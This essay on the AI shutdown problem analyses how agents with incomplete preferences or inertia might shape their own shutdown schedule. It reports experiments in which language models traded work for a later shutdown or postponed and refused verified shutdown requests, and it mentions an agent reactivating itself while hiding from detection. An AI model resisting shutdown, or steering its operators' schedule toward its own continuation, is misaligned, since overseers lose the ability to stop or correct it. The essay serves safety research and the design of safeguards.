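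This explanation overlaps with the others. Guney and Richter note that their model is a special case of reference-dependent utility, in which the value of each option depends on the one the agent starts from. In the example, the extra weight on losses works like a switching cost of 4 in one direction and 6 in the other. When value is measured from neither schedule, the late default is worth the smaller of 2 and 4, as the formula for switching costs implies. Bleichrodt (2007), in *Reference-dependent utility with shifting reference points and incomplete preferences*, connects this explanation with the remaining one, because preferences are incomplete when the reference point is always one of the available options and changes from one decision to the next.

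Some kinds of attachment give the agent no reason to act early. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that it can be rational to favour existing things of value because they exist. This reason for keeping a thing applies only if the thing is already the status quo. An agent that valued its schedule only in this way would have a reason to keep it once it was set, but no reason to favour either schedule beforehand. If the agent also thought that one schedule led to better work, that belief could still give it a motive to act early.

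### Gaps that a large enough improvement can close

With bonuses of 11, no improvement on the 10-point scale can close the agent's gap, and the gaps described in *Towards shutdownable agents* are unlimited too. The gaps in Mandler's book are more limited. A small improvement may not produce a preference, but people will give up one good for enough of another.

With bonuses of 4, as in the earlier example of repeated tasks, the agent's gap is limited. The late schedule scores higher on both functions, by 10 points on A and 2 on B, so the agent prefers it. If switching is free, the agent will move to the late schedule anyway and still has no reason to shape the default. If the late run scored only 6, switching to it would lower the score on B, so the default would decide the outcome, but influencing the default would lower the score on B too. With free switching, whenever the default affects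 the outcome, the two functions disagree about which default is better.

A switching cost changes this. With scores of 3 and 9, B would gain 2 from the late schedule but lose 3 by switching, so it vetoes the switch. The agent stays on an early schedule that both functions rank below the late one. At the setting stage, both functions favor the late default, because the 40-percentage-point shift is worth 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 points to B and 4 points to A. Both therefore favor influencing the default if doing so takes less than 0.8 points off the work.

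In general, if the bonus is *b* and *D* is greater than *b*, the late default is worth the smaller of *D* − *b* and *k* under function B, the one with less to gain. The table shows the most work the agent would give up for the 40-point shift, with *D* still at 6.

| | Switching cost of 1 | Switching cost of 3 | Switching cost of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap (bonus of 0) | 0.4 points | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
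| Limited gap (bonus of 4) | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Gap wider than the scale (bonus of 11) | None | None | None |

Operators who lock a schedule after setting it effectively make the switching cost very high. This gives an agent with no gap or a limited one more reason to influence the schedule beforehand, but it doesn't affect an agent whose gap is wider than any improvement a longer run could bring. However, a gap wide enough for legal summaries may be too narrow for a task where a longer run improves the work much more. With bonuses of 11 and a task scored from 0 to 100, a late run that scored 20 points more than an early one would be worth 9 points more to B, so a locked schedule would again give B a reason to influence it beforehand.

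## Do foresight and planning bring the incentive back?

An agent that has to fill in the maximum running time for its own next run has no default to keep. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) notes that Bewley's rule assumes a default, but the rule doesn't cover where the default came from. This omission is harmless when the decision maker is a bondholder who already owns the bonds, but it matters here because the agent is influencing the default itself.

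### Does inertia apply before there is a default?

If leaving the schedule alone counts as the default action at the setting stage, the inertial agent leaves it alone, just as it left the recommendation out of its status report.

Now suppose the agent must submit a form and no entry counts as the default. Neither function's top-ranked entry beats the other's, so inertia doesn't settle the choice. Something else must, such as a coin toss, a rule for adding up the two functions, or habit. A model trained mostly on long jobs might enter 110,000 steps because that is what it usually enters. Inertia would then preserve that entry for the whole run, although the agent never had a motive to run for longer.

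Giving the form a default entry is the obvious repair, but somebody has to choose that entry. If the agent can influence the choice, the same question comes up one stage earlier, so each default seems to need an earlier one. For example, the entry might come from a template, the template from a settings file, and the settings file from notes that the agent keeps.

This regress is less serious than it looks, because the agent needs a default only at the earliest stage it can influence. If it does nothing there, the next default arises without its influence, and so on down to the schedule itself. The argument is most vulnerable at that first stage, because an arbitrary choice there affects every later stage, including the schedule.

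Designers could end the regress at switch-on, since the agent did nothing before then, and treat everything it finds at that point as the default. But that default would include anything an earlier run left behind. They could instead stipulate that leaving the schedule alone is the default action at every stage, but this fails when the agent has to submit something, because "leaving it alone" then has no clear meaning. Choosing the schedule by coin toss needs no default and leaves the agent nothing to gain from earlier effort. But operators who would have chosen the early schedule 65% of the time would then get it only half the time.

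### A detour through the late schedule

Even with a default in place, an agent can face several choices in a row. Suppose the default is early shutdown with work scoring 3. The agent may switch to late shutdown with work scoring 9. From there it may switch to early shutdown with work scoring 5, which it can't reach directly from the default. (Perhaps the late schedule unlocks better case files, which the agent can keep if it returns to an early schedule.) Function A still adds 11 points for a long run, and function B still adds 11 for a short run.

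| Where the agent ends up | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Early, score 3 (the default) | 3 | 14 |
| Late, score 9 | 20 | 9 |
| Early, score 5 | 5 | 16 |

An agent that doesn't account for its later choices refuses the first switch because B would fall from 14 to 9. It stays with a score of 3 and misses an early run that scores 5, even though both functions rank that run higher.

Predicting its own later choices doesn't help the agent here. It predicts that once it has switched, the late schedule will be its new default, and that it will then refuse to go back because A would fall from 20 to 5. The first switch therefore leads to a late run scoring 9, so the agent refuses to switch. Thornley's theorem about shutdown buttons assumes an agent that predicts its later choices in this way, and Thorstad notes that some authors reject this backward reasoning as a principle of choice over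 time.

An agent that adopts a plan and keeps to it compares three plans: staying (the default), switching once, and switching twice. Only switching twice is better than staying on both functions, so the agent chooses that plan. It must then make the second switch, even though it would not do so if it applied inertia afresh at that point.

The predicting agent also starts the detour if the default is always the schedule it had at switch-on. It foresees that after the first switch, it will still compare both remaining options with the early run scoring 3, and that only the early run scoring 5 beats that run on both functions.

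Whenever the agent gains, it ends with a better early run. When outcomes are certain and the gap is wider than the scale, no plan that changes the length can beat the default plan on both functions. Foresight then gives the agent a reason to improve its work at the default length, but not to change that length.

How the designers state the rule matters, though. In a comment on Wentworth's *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley suggests that the agent first discard every option to which it prefers another, then use "stick with what you have" as a tiebreaker. In this example, the agent discards its default because it prefers the early run scoring 5. That leaves this early run and the late run. The agent holds neither, so the tiebreaker doesn't choose between them. If it then chooses at random, it runs late half the time. To avoid this, the rule has to let the agent move only to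 a plan that it prefers to the default.

The detour can also go wrong if the operators lock the schedule after the first switch, which would leave B with a late shutdown. B accepts this risk to gain 2 points of early work as long as the chance of a lock is below two in seven, or about 29%.

The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose the default is a late run scoring 9, and the agent can reach a late run scoring 10 only by first accepting an early schedule and then leaving it. Both functions favour this plan. Operators who see the early schedule may think the matter is settled, while the agent already intends to abandon it. A reader commenting on Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* raises the same concern about agents that break ties in favour of their starting point, imagining one that arranges to reactivate itself later and then goes quiet to avoid detection.

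### Money pumps and keeping to a plan

A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have had for free. The free swapping that Mandler warns against is an example, because an agent could swap an early run scoring 5 for a late run scoring 9, and then swap the late run for an early run scoring 3. An agent with step-by-step inertia refuses the first swap.

Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The step-by-step inertial agent avoids the money pump but is not opportunistic, because it misses the better early run in the detour.

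Planning fixes this only if the agent sticks to its plan, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes the philosopher Edward McClennen, who describes it as a cooperative arrangement between a person's present and future selves, and says the fundamental problem is whether it is psychologically feasible. Resolute plans are also harder to compute. A resolute agent's choice can depend on parts of the decision tree it has already left behind, so one can't find its plan just by solving each later stage separately and working backwards.

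Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* argues that some money pumps work even against agents with foresight, and that resoluteness is a poor way to avoid them. One premise in this debate is that it is irrational for a preference between options to depend on the past. Thornley replies that this hardly matters to people building an agent, who need to know only whether they can train it to make a plan and stick to it. If they can, money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences. The premise is also an odd objection to an inertial agent, whose default already makes its choices depend on the past.

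Neutral agents face another money pump because they violate Independence, and Thornley accepts that this might lead them to change their own preferences. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult and resource-intensive for the agent, and probably easy for people to notice.

### Looking ahead before the default is set

Foresight can remove an incentive as well as create one. A score-maximiser that can switch freely at the choice stage has no reason to influence the default, but it has to predict its later choices to see this. If it treats the default as final, it spends effort influencing it. It then switches to the late schedule whenever it gets the early one, so it ends up with a score of 7 instead of 9.

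For the agent with functions A and B, prediction changes nothing, because the default really is final.

Planning gives this agent a better option than influencing the default. Influencing the default gives it a 75% chance of late shutdown, with scores of 1 or 7. It could get the same chance without that effort by leaving the default alone, keeping the late schedule if it comes up, and otherwise switching to it with a probability of 62%. The scores would then be 3 or 9, a gain of 2 points on both functions. An agent that can commit to switching freely later therefore never has a reason to spend effort on the default beforehand, because some plan without the effort is always better on both functions.

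This is only partly reassuring. If the agent's default plan is to leave everything alone, it keeps that plan. But if a routine for influencing the default is already running when the agent takes over, the agent will stop it only by switching to a plan that both functions prefer. With the original odds, every such plan makes late shutdown at least 63% likely. The agent stops influencing its default and instead overrides it at the choice stage. If the operators lock schedules after setting them, the agent can't override the default, so it lets the routine continue.

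### Contracts that close the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by its own standards if it commits in advance to acting as though those preferences were complete. Wentworth had earlier argued that nothing was wrong with incomplete preferences, and he credits Nate Soares with changing his mind.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive three random offers to trade it for another. Either can veto a trade. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Both therefore prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

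Before any offers arrive, John and David sign a contract. John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. If one kind of trade comes up more often than the other, the contract sets the probability of giving up each veto so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only net effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni when they would have had mushroom, which they both want.

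Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any three options where the agent prefers one to another but can't rank the third against either. The agent keeps gaining from such contracts until its preferences are complete enough for a single utility function to describe them. Petersen calls this process *trammelling*.

The argument carries over to shutdown schedules. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which of two equally likely situations it will face. In one, the default is a late run with poor work, which scores 4, and the agent can switch to an early run that scores 5. In the other, the default is an early run that scores 5, and the agent can switch to a late run that scores 9.

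| | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the default in both situations | 10 | 10 |
| Switch in both situations | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Once the agent knows its situation, switching always scores worse under one of the two functions, so the agent doesn't switch. Before it knows, a commitment to switch in either situation scores better under both. An agent that applies inertia to whole plans will therefore make this commitment, and would give up nearly 2.5 points of work to do so. It then changes its shutdown time in every case, even though the overall chance of a late run is still 50%.

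If the agent switches only some of the time in one of the situations, the overall chance of a late run can be anywhere between about 33% and 71%, rather than exactly 50%, with both functions still gaining. Choosing among these plans is a bargaining problem between the two functions that their vetoes don't settle.

A reader of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* asked why trammelling is bad if it leaves the overall probability of shutdown unchanged. Another replied that people want to choose when the button gets pressed. An agent that presses the button when they don't want it pressed, and blocks it equally often when they do, takes that choice away from them. This seems right, and the same goes for a schedule, because the operators in the example picked a default for each situation and the agent overrode both.

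Wentworth and Lorell suggest that their agents' odd mix of far-sighted contracts and short-sighted trading could arise if a designer, or a training process, optimises the preferences beforehand and the agent then acts on them one step at a time. Such an agent may also have a reason to influence its default without changing the default's length. In the detour example, it would foresee that it would refuse to switch, and both functions would favour making the early run that scores 5 the default from the start.

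### Petersen's rule

Petersen replies that incomplete preferences don't lead to missed gains by themselves. Petersen says Wentworth and Lorell assume an agent that looks only one step ahead and leaves a default only for something it prefers. Other agents with the same preferences don't miss those gains. This is a sound criticism of a general claim about incomplete preferences. But the agent Petersen says they assume is the step-by-step inertial agent, so their argument still holds for inertial agents.

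Petersen's alternative is *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each point the agent considers the plans still open to it and discards any that is worse than another. Among the rest, it avoids any plan worse than something it could have had earlier, and may choose freely from what remains. The rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences. In the money pump above, an agent that has moved from an early run scoring 5 to a late run will refuse an early run scoring 3, because it remembers that it could have kept the 5.

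Petersen proves that agents following this rule are opportunistic. For agents that simply make a new plan at each step, the proof applies under certainty, and under uncertainty if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. That condition could fail when operators set the default, since they might base their choice on how they predict the agent will respond. Another theorem removes the condition for agents that reason backwards from their predicted choices.

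Petersen and Eric Chen address the separate question of whether the rule leads to trammelling. For an agent that knows its whole decision tree, they offer a conceptual argument rather than a theorem. They describe a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it doesn't follow that it preferred the hay all along.

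Petersen proves theorems about an agent that meets choices it never anticipated, assuming that no chance events occur along the way. If the new choices bring no new outcomes, no trammelling occurs. If they do bring new outcomes, some gaps may close, but only up to a limit. Suppose the outcomes fall into groups, where the agent ranks everything within a group and nothing across groups. Then the number of outcomes open to arbitrary choice never falls below the number of groups, however many decisions the agent makes.

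With functions A and B, each run length is such a group, so the best early run and the best late run both stay acceptable, and the agent never develops a settled preference for running late. The result doesn't extend to the limited gaps discussed earlier. With bonuses of 4, the agent ranks a late run scoring 9 above an early run scoring 3 but can't rank it against an early run scoring 6, so the outcomes don't fall into separate groups.

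The rule also doesn't favour the default. In the detour example, it rules out staying on the early run that scores 3 and permits the other two runs, including the late one.

### Has the agent chosen its own default?

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the rule moves all the trammelling to the moment the agent is switched on. The agent somehow picks one of the acceptable plans, and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan. If the plan involves a late shutdown, the agent makes sure that shutdown comes late and stops the operators from changing this. For the shutdown problem, Wentworth doesn't care whether the agent had to choose that plan or merely happened to.

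Petersen answers that picking an option once doesn't reveal a preference for it, since an agent offered the same options again might pick differently. Petersen argues that if several shutdown times were acceptable to the agent at the start, it has no reason to shift probability between them. Petersen agrees that this isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and relies on the other conditions in Thornley's proposal for that. Wentworth remained unsure whether the approach solves the problem, because people need the agent's actual behaviour to show a gap.

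Thornley discusses those other conditions in the comments on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, and accepts that a resolute agent will sometimes act as if it had completed its preferences. But trammelling can only turn gaps into preferences, not reverse a preference the agent already has. An agent that satisfies Neutrality already prefers not to resist shutdown when resistance is costly.

In the legal-summary example, trammelling could undermine that preference indirectly only by making the agent prefer a late run scoring 7 to an early run scoring 3. According to Thornley, that could happen only if the agent first chose between those two runs as certainties and later faced lotteries in which both lengths were possible. The agent would have to give a length zero probability and later raise that probability, which a competent agent won't do.

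This is a good answer to the worry about influence that takes effort, but it doesn't apply to the commitment to switch in both situations. That commitment makes late runs better and early runs no worse. If making it takes no effort, Neutrality requires it, just as it required the conditional default for rich and thin legal cases.

An agent that picks a plan at switch-on may or may not have chosen its own default, depending on the plan. It could plan to run for 110,000 steps whatever the operators later decide, or to follow whichever schedule they set.

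| Plan at switch-on | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Always run late | 20 | 9 |
| Always stop early | 3 | 14 |
| Follow the operators' schedule | 8.95 | 12.25 |

No plan in the table beats another on both functions, so Petersen's rule permits all of them. An agent that picks the first and keeps to it has chosen its own default in every sense that matters to the operators. Their schedule is now a departure from its plan, and it will hold to the plan if it can. It needed no preference for running late to get there. (A neutral agent would avoid this if ignoring the operators took any effort.)

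Inertia can help here in a way that Petersen's rule doesn't. If designers make following the operators' schedule the default plan, the agent will leave it only for a plan that both functions prefer. Neither fixed plan meets that condition, but the commitment to switch in both situations would, where it is available. The designers also have to supply the default plan before the agent makes its first choice. Otherwise, the regress of defaults ends with whatever plan the agent happens to pick.

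## What experiments with trained agents show

The legal-summary example comes from a test of real language models in *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026). Carissa Cullen and colleagues adapted agents to have no preference about how long they run, then offered them better odds of a late shutdown in exchange for worse work. The study is the closest thing to an experiment on the setting stage, although its agents aren't inertial.

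### A reward for varying the length of runs

The training method comes from Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They had simple agents play the same small gridworld 64 times in a row. In their main example, a run ended after four moves by default. Stepping on a shutdown-delay button added four more, which put a more valuable coin within reach. For collecting a coin of value *c* in run number *i*, the agent earned

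*λ*^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *N* is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, *k* is the number of available lengths, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, and *λ* is a constant set to 0.9. This reward is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

Suppose the agent can choose between two run lengths. In the second run, a coin counts for about 5% less if the agent repeats its first length and about 5% more if it switches. An agent that chose the same length every time would get only about 4% of a coin's value by run 64. The agent can't tell the runs apart, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that an agent maximizes its expected reward by choosing between the lengths at random with equal probability, then collecting as much as it can in a run of that length.

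Agents trained on an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time, while DReST agents pressed it about half the time. The DReST agents collected 90% of the value available at their chosen run length, compared with 94% for the ordinary agents. They also still chose between run lengths fairly randomly when one offered up to ten times as much value as the other. This randomness is useful for shutdown because a longer run often allows much better work.

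However, this training discourages inertia. The four-move run is the default in the gridworld, and an agent that always kept to it would lose reward just as fast as one that always pressed the button. The training produces agents like the coin-tosser described earlier, whose later choices erase the effect of any earlier influence on the default.

Cullen and colleagues then used DReST to train neural networks on many gridworlds and tested them on new ones. These agents collected 74% of the available value, compared with 64% to 67% for agents trained on an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

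### Paying for a later shutdown

The researchers also fine-tuned four small language models. In most training prompts, the model chose between an early and a late shutdown, and between better and worse work at each time. DReST rewarded the model for varying the shutdown time and for choosing the better work. For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning rewarded only the score.

After DReST training, the models nearly always chose the better work on new kinds of task, and chose fairly randomly between early and late. On a scale where 0 means always the same length and 1 means an even split, they scored between 0.65 and 0.88, while no model scored above 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. (The papers call this measure NEUTRALITY, in capitals, to distinguish it from the condition Neutrality.)

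The main test used 500 prompts like the legal-summary example, where a score-maximiser would influence the shutdown odds every time and a neutral agent never would. A follow-up used 300 prompts where influencing the odds raises the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table shows how often each model chose to influence its shutdown. It uses results that Cullen and colleagues revised in October 2026, after finding that the order of the options had partly caused some of their earlier results. For the revision, they reran the experiments with bigger models, a random option order and reasoning before each answer.

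| Model | Main test: untrained | Main test: ordinary | Main test: DReST | Small gain: untrained | Small gain: ordinary | Small gain: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 62.1% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.6% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

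Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DReST lowered the rate at which models influenced their shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points on the main test and by 17 to 27 points when the gain was small. This is progress, since no training prompt had asked the models to choose between odds. But on the main test, every model still influenced its shutdown in about two thirds of its answers or more, and Gemma did so in 93%.

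These models choose fairly randomly between an early and a late run when either is certain, yet they usually give up points to make the late run more likely. They resemble Thornley's ice-cream customer, who is willing to spin the wheel on Monday but pays to bias it on Tuesday. The derivation of Neutrality assumes an agent competent enough to avoid this inconsistency, and small models may not be. Their choices also depend on the expected score, whereas a neutral agent would ignore the size of the gain. After DReST training, Gemma's rate fell from 93% on the main test to 73% when the gain was small.

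Could DReST just have made every answer more random? If so, the rates would have moved towards 50%. With small gains they fell below 50% for Qwen and, barely, for Granite. The models also behaved sensibly in the control tests:

- When influence improved the work at one length and worsened it at neither, DReST models chose it in 95% to 100% of answers.
- When influence lowered both the expected score and the score at each length, they chose it in only 3% to 8%.
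- They gave up points to make an *earlier* shutdown more likely in at most 2.4% of answers.

These controls are evidence against general randomness as the explanation for the fall in influence, but they don't show that the models are neutral, because a score-maximiser would make the same choices. Cullen and colleagues also raised the untrained Qwen model's sampling temperature, which makes less likely words come up more often. At temperatures that kept its answers readable, its rate of influence changed by at most about two points. But no temperature made the model as random as DReST did, so equal randomness from another source might still produce part of the fall.

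The test also provides little evidence about inertia. Each prompt describes the shutdown odds "right now", and these stay in place if the model doesn't act, so the high rates show that the models readily abandon a stated status quo. But their choices before DReST training show a strong preference about when to shut down, so they could have switched even if they were following an inertia rule. The new odds are also final, so the test can't show whether these models would stop making sacrifices for influence if they could switch freely later.

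### What happens when the request arrives

Most shutdown experiments start after the setting stage, when someone has already ordered or announced a shutdown. In Schlatter and colleagues' test with maths problems, for example, three models usually got past the shutdown script. Two further results in Thorstad suggest that confusing instructions largely caused this. When Schlatter and colleagues told Grok 4, which had resisted most, that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction, its rate of resistance fell to 2%. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told three models that a more capable system would replace them after the shutdown, and none of them resisted, even though this would have given a model trying to preserve itself more reason to resist.

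In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a way to check whether a shutdown request was genuine. They inserted a request into a recording of an agent's work, then let a model continue from there. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. The team tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, 63,000 tests in total.

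| Source of tasks | Did not comply | Share of these that postponed or refused | Share of these that came after verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 0.8% | 17% | 25.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% | 29% | 11.4% |
| SWE-chat (recorded sessions with developers) | 1.4% | 70.5% | 60.8% |

When models didn't comply on the two benchmarks, they mostly kept working. In the developer sessions, they more often asked to postpone or refused, usually after learning that the request was genuine. In one benchmark test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. Some postponements look like mistakes. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses from developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but selected the action for postponing.

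Noncompliance rates vary widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of the Terminal-Bench tests, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any setting. In separate runs without a signature check, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error, stopping in 26 of 32 cases when Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results. A model that acts on such text might also follow a schedule that an earlier run left in its files.

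These results suggest that current models mostly accept a shutdown once somebody requests it, especially if they can verify the request. But a model could comply because it is inertial, obedient or indifferent to when it stops. The tests also leave out the setting stage. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant. They suggest that future tests let agents influence whether and when a request comes.

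### Do language models keep defaults?

Influencing a default has a lasting effect only if the agent keeps whichever default it gets. Language models often keep defaults in choices unrelated to shutdown. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had six models buy groceries in a simulated online shop. When the shop preselected a target product, the models kept it about 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% with a high level of reasoning. When nothing was preselected, they chose the target about half the time. Each product was the target for half of the agents, so a preference for particular products can't explain the difference.

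Reasoning had a much larger effect on some models. With reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 48% of the time, down from 84%, which is about the rate expected by chance. The agents may also have been indifferent between the products. The experiment didn't rule this out, because it didn't include the improvement test for preferential gaps.

Accepting a default can also be good judgement. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), models chose between baskets of hidden prizes and lost points for looking inside. The default was the basket with the most prizes. People accepted it about 88% of the time and several models 99% to 100% of the time, according to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. But GPT-4o Mini, a small model, earned about 180 points when it was offered a default and 143 when it wasn't. The journal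 version, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026), reports that newer reasoning models are less sensitive to such cues, though at a substantial cost.

Small changes in wording can make a model keep or abandon the same default. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, asked seven models how many tokens to take from a shared pool, from 0 to 30, with a number already filled in. When the prompt said the model could keep that number or choose another, the default raised the probability of the model choosing it by an average of 70 percentage points. When the prompt told the model to select whatever number it preferred, the increase was 42 points. For a default of 26, which no sensible strategy in the game recommends, Qwen3.5-9B's probability of choosing it fell from 90% under the first prompt to zero under the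 second.

Inertia in these models therefore depends partly on the sentence that presents the default. An agent that writes the prompt for its next run could change how firmly it keeps to its schedule in that run without changing the schedule.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models for *omission bias*, a preference for not acting, by describing each dilemma twice with the default reversed. In one version of a dilemma, a friend is waiting for your permission to put down an injured deer. In the other, the friend will put it down unless you stop them. A model that does nothing in both versions lets the deer live in one and die in the other, so it is favouring inaction rather than either outcome.

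Eight models showed omission bias in 6% to 55% of 218 dilemmas. Larger models showed it less often than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's rate was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. The average rate was 30% on these dilemmas, which Lee and colleagues selected as likely to provoke the bias, and 17% on a random sample from the wider pool. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias but was still inconsistent, choosing to act in both versions 23% of the time, more than any other model.

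### A two-stage experiment

None of these experiments first establishes that an agent keeps its shutdown default and then lets the same agent influence that default. Such an experiment could combine Lee and colleagues' reversed defaults with Cullen and colleagues' test of influence:

1. Give the agent an early default and offer it a free switch to the late schedule. In a separate trial, reverse the two. Record how often it keeps the default, then improve the alternative slightly to check that it isn't just indifferent.
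2. In a new trial, before anyone has fixed the default, tell the agent about the choice it will face. Offer it the chance to raise the late schedule's odds from 35% to 75% in exchange for worse work at either length.
3. Draw the default at random with the resulting odds, and let the agent keep it or switch.

Experimenters could vary how much work is lost in the second step and use fine-tuning to vary the strength of the agent's inertia. The fine-tuning should cover only the choice stage. Otherwise, it might also teach the agent how to behave at the setting stage.

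Let *s* be the share of trials in which the agent keeps its default, whichever it is. The effort then raises the chance of actually running late by 40 × (2*s* − 1) percentage points. With scores of 3 and 9, an agent that ranks the schedules by score at the setting stage should give up at most 2.4 × (2*s* − 1) points of work. The three positions therefore predict different limits:

| | Keeps the default half the time | Keeps it three times in four | Always keeps it |
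|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ranks the schedules beforehand, and its influence on the default lasts | None | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Agent ranks the schedules beforehand, but operators restore the original odds | None | None | None |
| Agent is neutral | None | None | None |

The first row is the expected result if inertia gives the agent a reason to shape the default, and the last row is the expected result if it doesn't. If the answer depends on how people define the default, the same agent should follow the first row when the latest schedule counts as the default and the second row when operators cancel the agent's influence, provided it knows which rule applies. If the inertia comes from a penalty for switching, the limit should rise with that penalty until the agent stops switching.

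The experiment also needs some trials in which a script for influencing the default is already running and stopping it would restore the lost points. Only these trials would distinguish a neutral agent, which would stop the script, from the inertial agent with functions A and B, which would let it run.

Another check is whether the agent looks ahead. An agent that prefers the late schedule and knows it can switch for free later should stop paying to influence the default. If it keeps paying, it probably isn't taking its later choice into account, and its behaviour when the default is set would reveal little about the incentives that inertia creates.

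Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 95% or more for the two benchmarks but 79% for the developer sessions. Placing a form for setting the next run's time limit in a recorded session might therefore give more realistic results than asking directly about shutdown.

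Qwen3-14B influenced its shutdown in 68% of answers after DReST training, though nobody had trained it to be inertial, so a high rate of influence wouldn't by itself show that inertia was the cause. Better evidence would be a rate that rises as inertia gets stronger while the loss of work stays the same. Qwen's rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With five training runs at each strength and a similar spread, a difference of 7 points between weak and strong inertia would be about three times its standard error.

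## Safeguards against an agent choosing its own default

### Fixing the schedule before the agent starts

If operators fix the schedule before they start the agent, the setting stage ends before the agent can act. In the legal-summary example, writing a runtime script would then lower the work's score by 2 points without changing the odds, so even the score-maximiser wouldn't write it.

Operators will sometimes need to change the schedule later. They can sign each change with a cryptographic key that the agent doesn't hold, and make the program that stops the agent ignore unsigned changes. This prevents the agent from changing the schedule by editing a configuration file or forging a message, provided it can't edit the program itself. The agent could still get a change accepted by persuading the person with the key to sign it, because the signature only proves who approved the change.

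Deciding early also means deciding with less information. In the earlier example with an even mix of rich and thin cases, a late run scores 10 on a rich case and 8 on a thin one. Operators who choose before anyone has read the case give late runs to both kinds alike, for an expected score of 5.10. If they waited and gave the same number of late runs only to rich cases, the expected score would be 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 10 = 5.45. Even when operators decide early, an agent running today can still influence the schedule they set for tomorrow's run.

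### Making non-interference the default action

When the agent is already running, designers can make leaving the schedule alone its default action. This stops the inertial agent with functions A and B from influencing the schedule as long as the two functions disagree about whether to do so, even when influence takes no effort. It doesn't stop the score-maximiser, which strictly prefers to influence the schedule.

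Every form or template through which the agent could affect its schedule needs a preselected entry meaning "the operators decide". If the operators forget to decide, the early schedule can apply, though they will lose some good long runs. They also have to check templates from earlier runs for schedule recommendations. The safeguard fails wherever both functions favour influence, which can happen when the gap is limited and the schedule is locked.

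### Random draws and expiry dates

Operators can use a weighted draw that gives the early schedule a 65% chance and the late one 35%, so they get their usual mix and nothing the agent does changes the result. They can also draw in only some cases and use their judgement in the rest, provided the agent can't tell in advance which it will be. The score-maximiser gains 2.4 points from its effort when operators use their judgement and nothing when they draw. Drawing in one case in six reduces the average gain to 2 points, which equals what the effort takes off the work. By the figures above, operators lose only about 0.06 points by drawing this often.

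The more an agent has at stake, the more often operators must use the draw to discourage it from shaping its default. Member A values the late schedule 17 points above the early one, so if it controlled the setting stage, operators would have to use the draw in about 71% of cases. They would also have to fix the draw's weights before the agent starts, because otherwise it could try to influence them.

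Another option is to let the schedule expire unless people renew it, so that someone must actively approve a late run. The agent then can't gain time by being overlooked, though some good runs will lapse.

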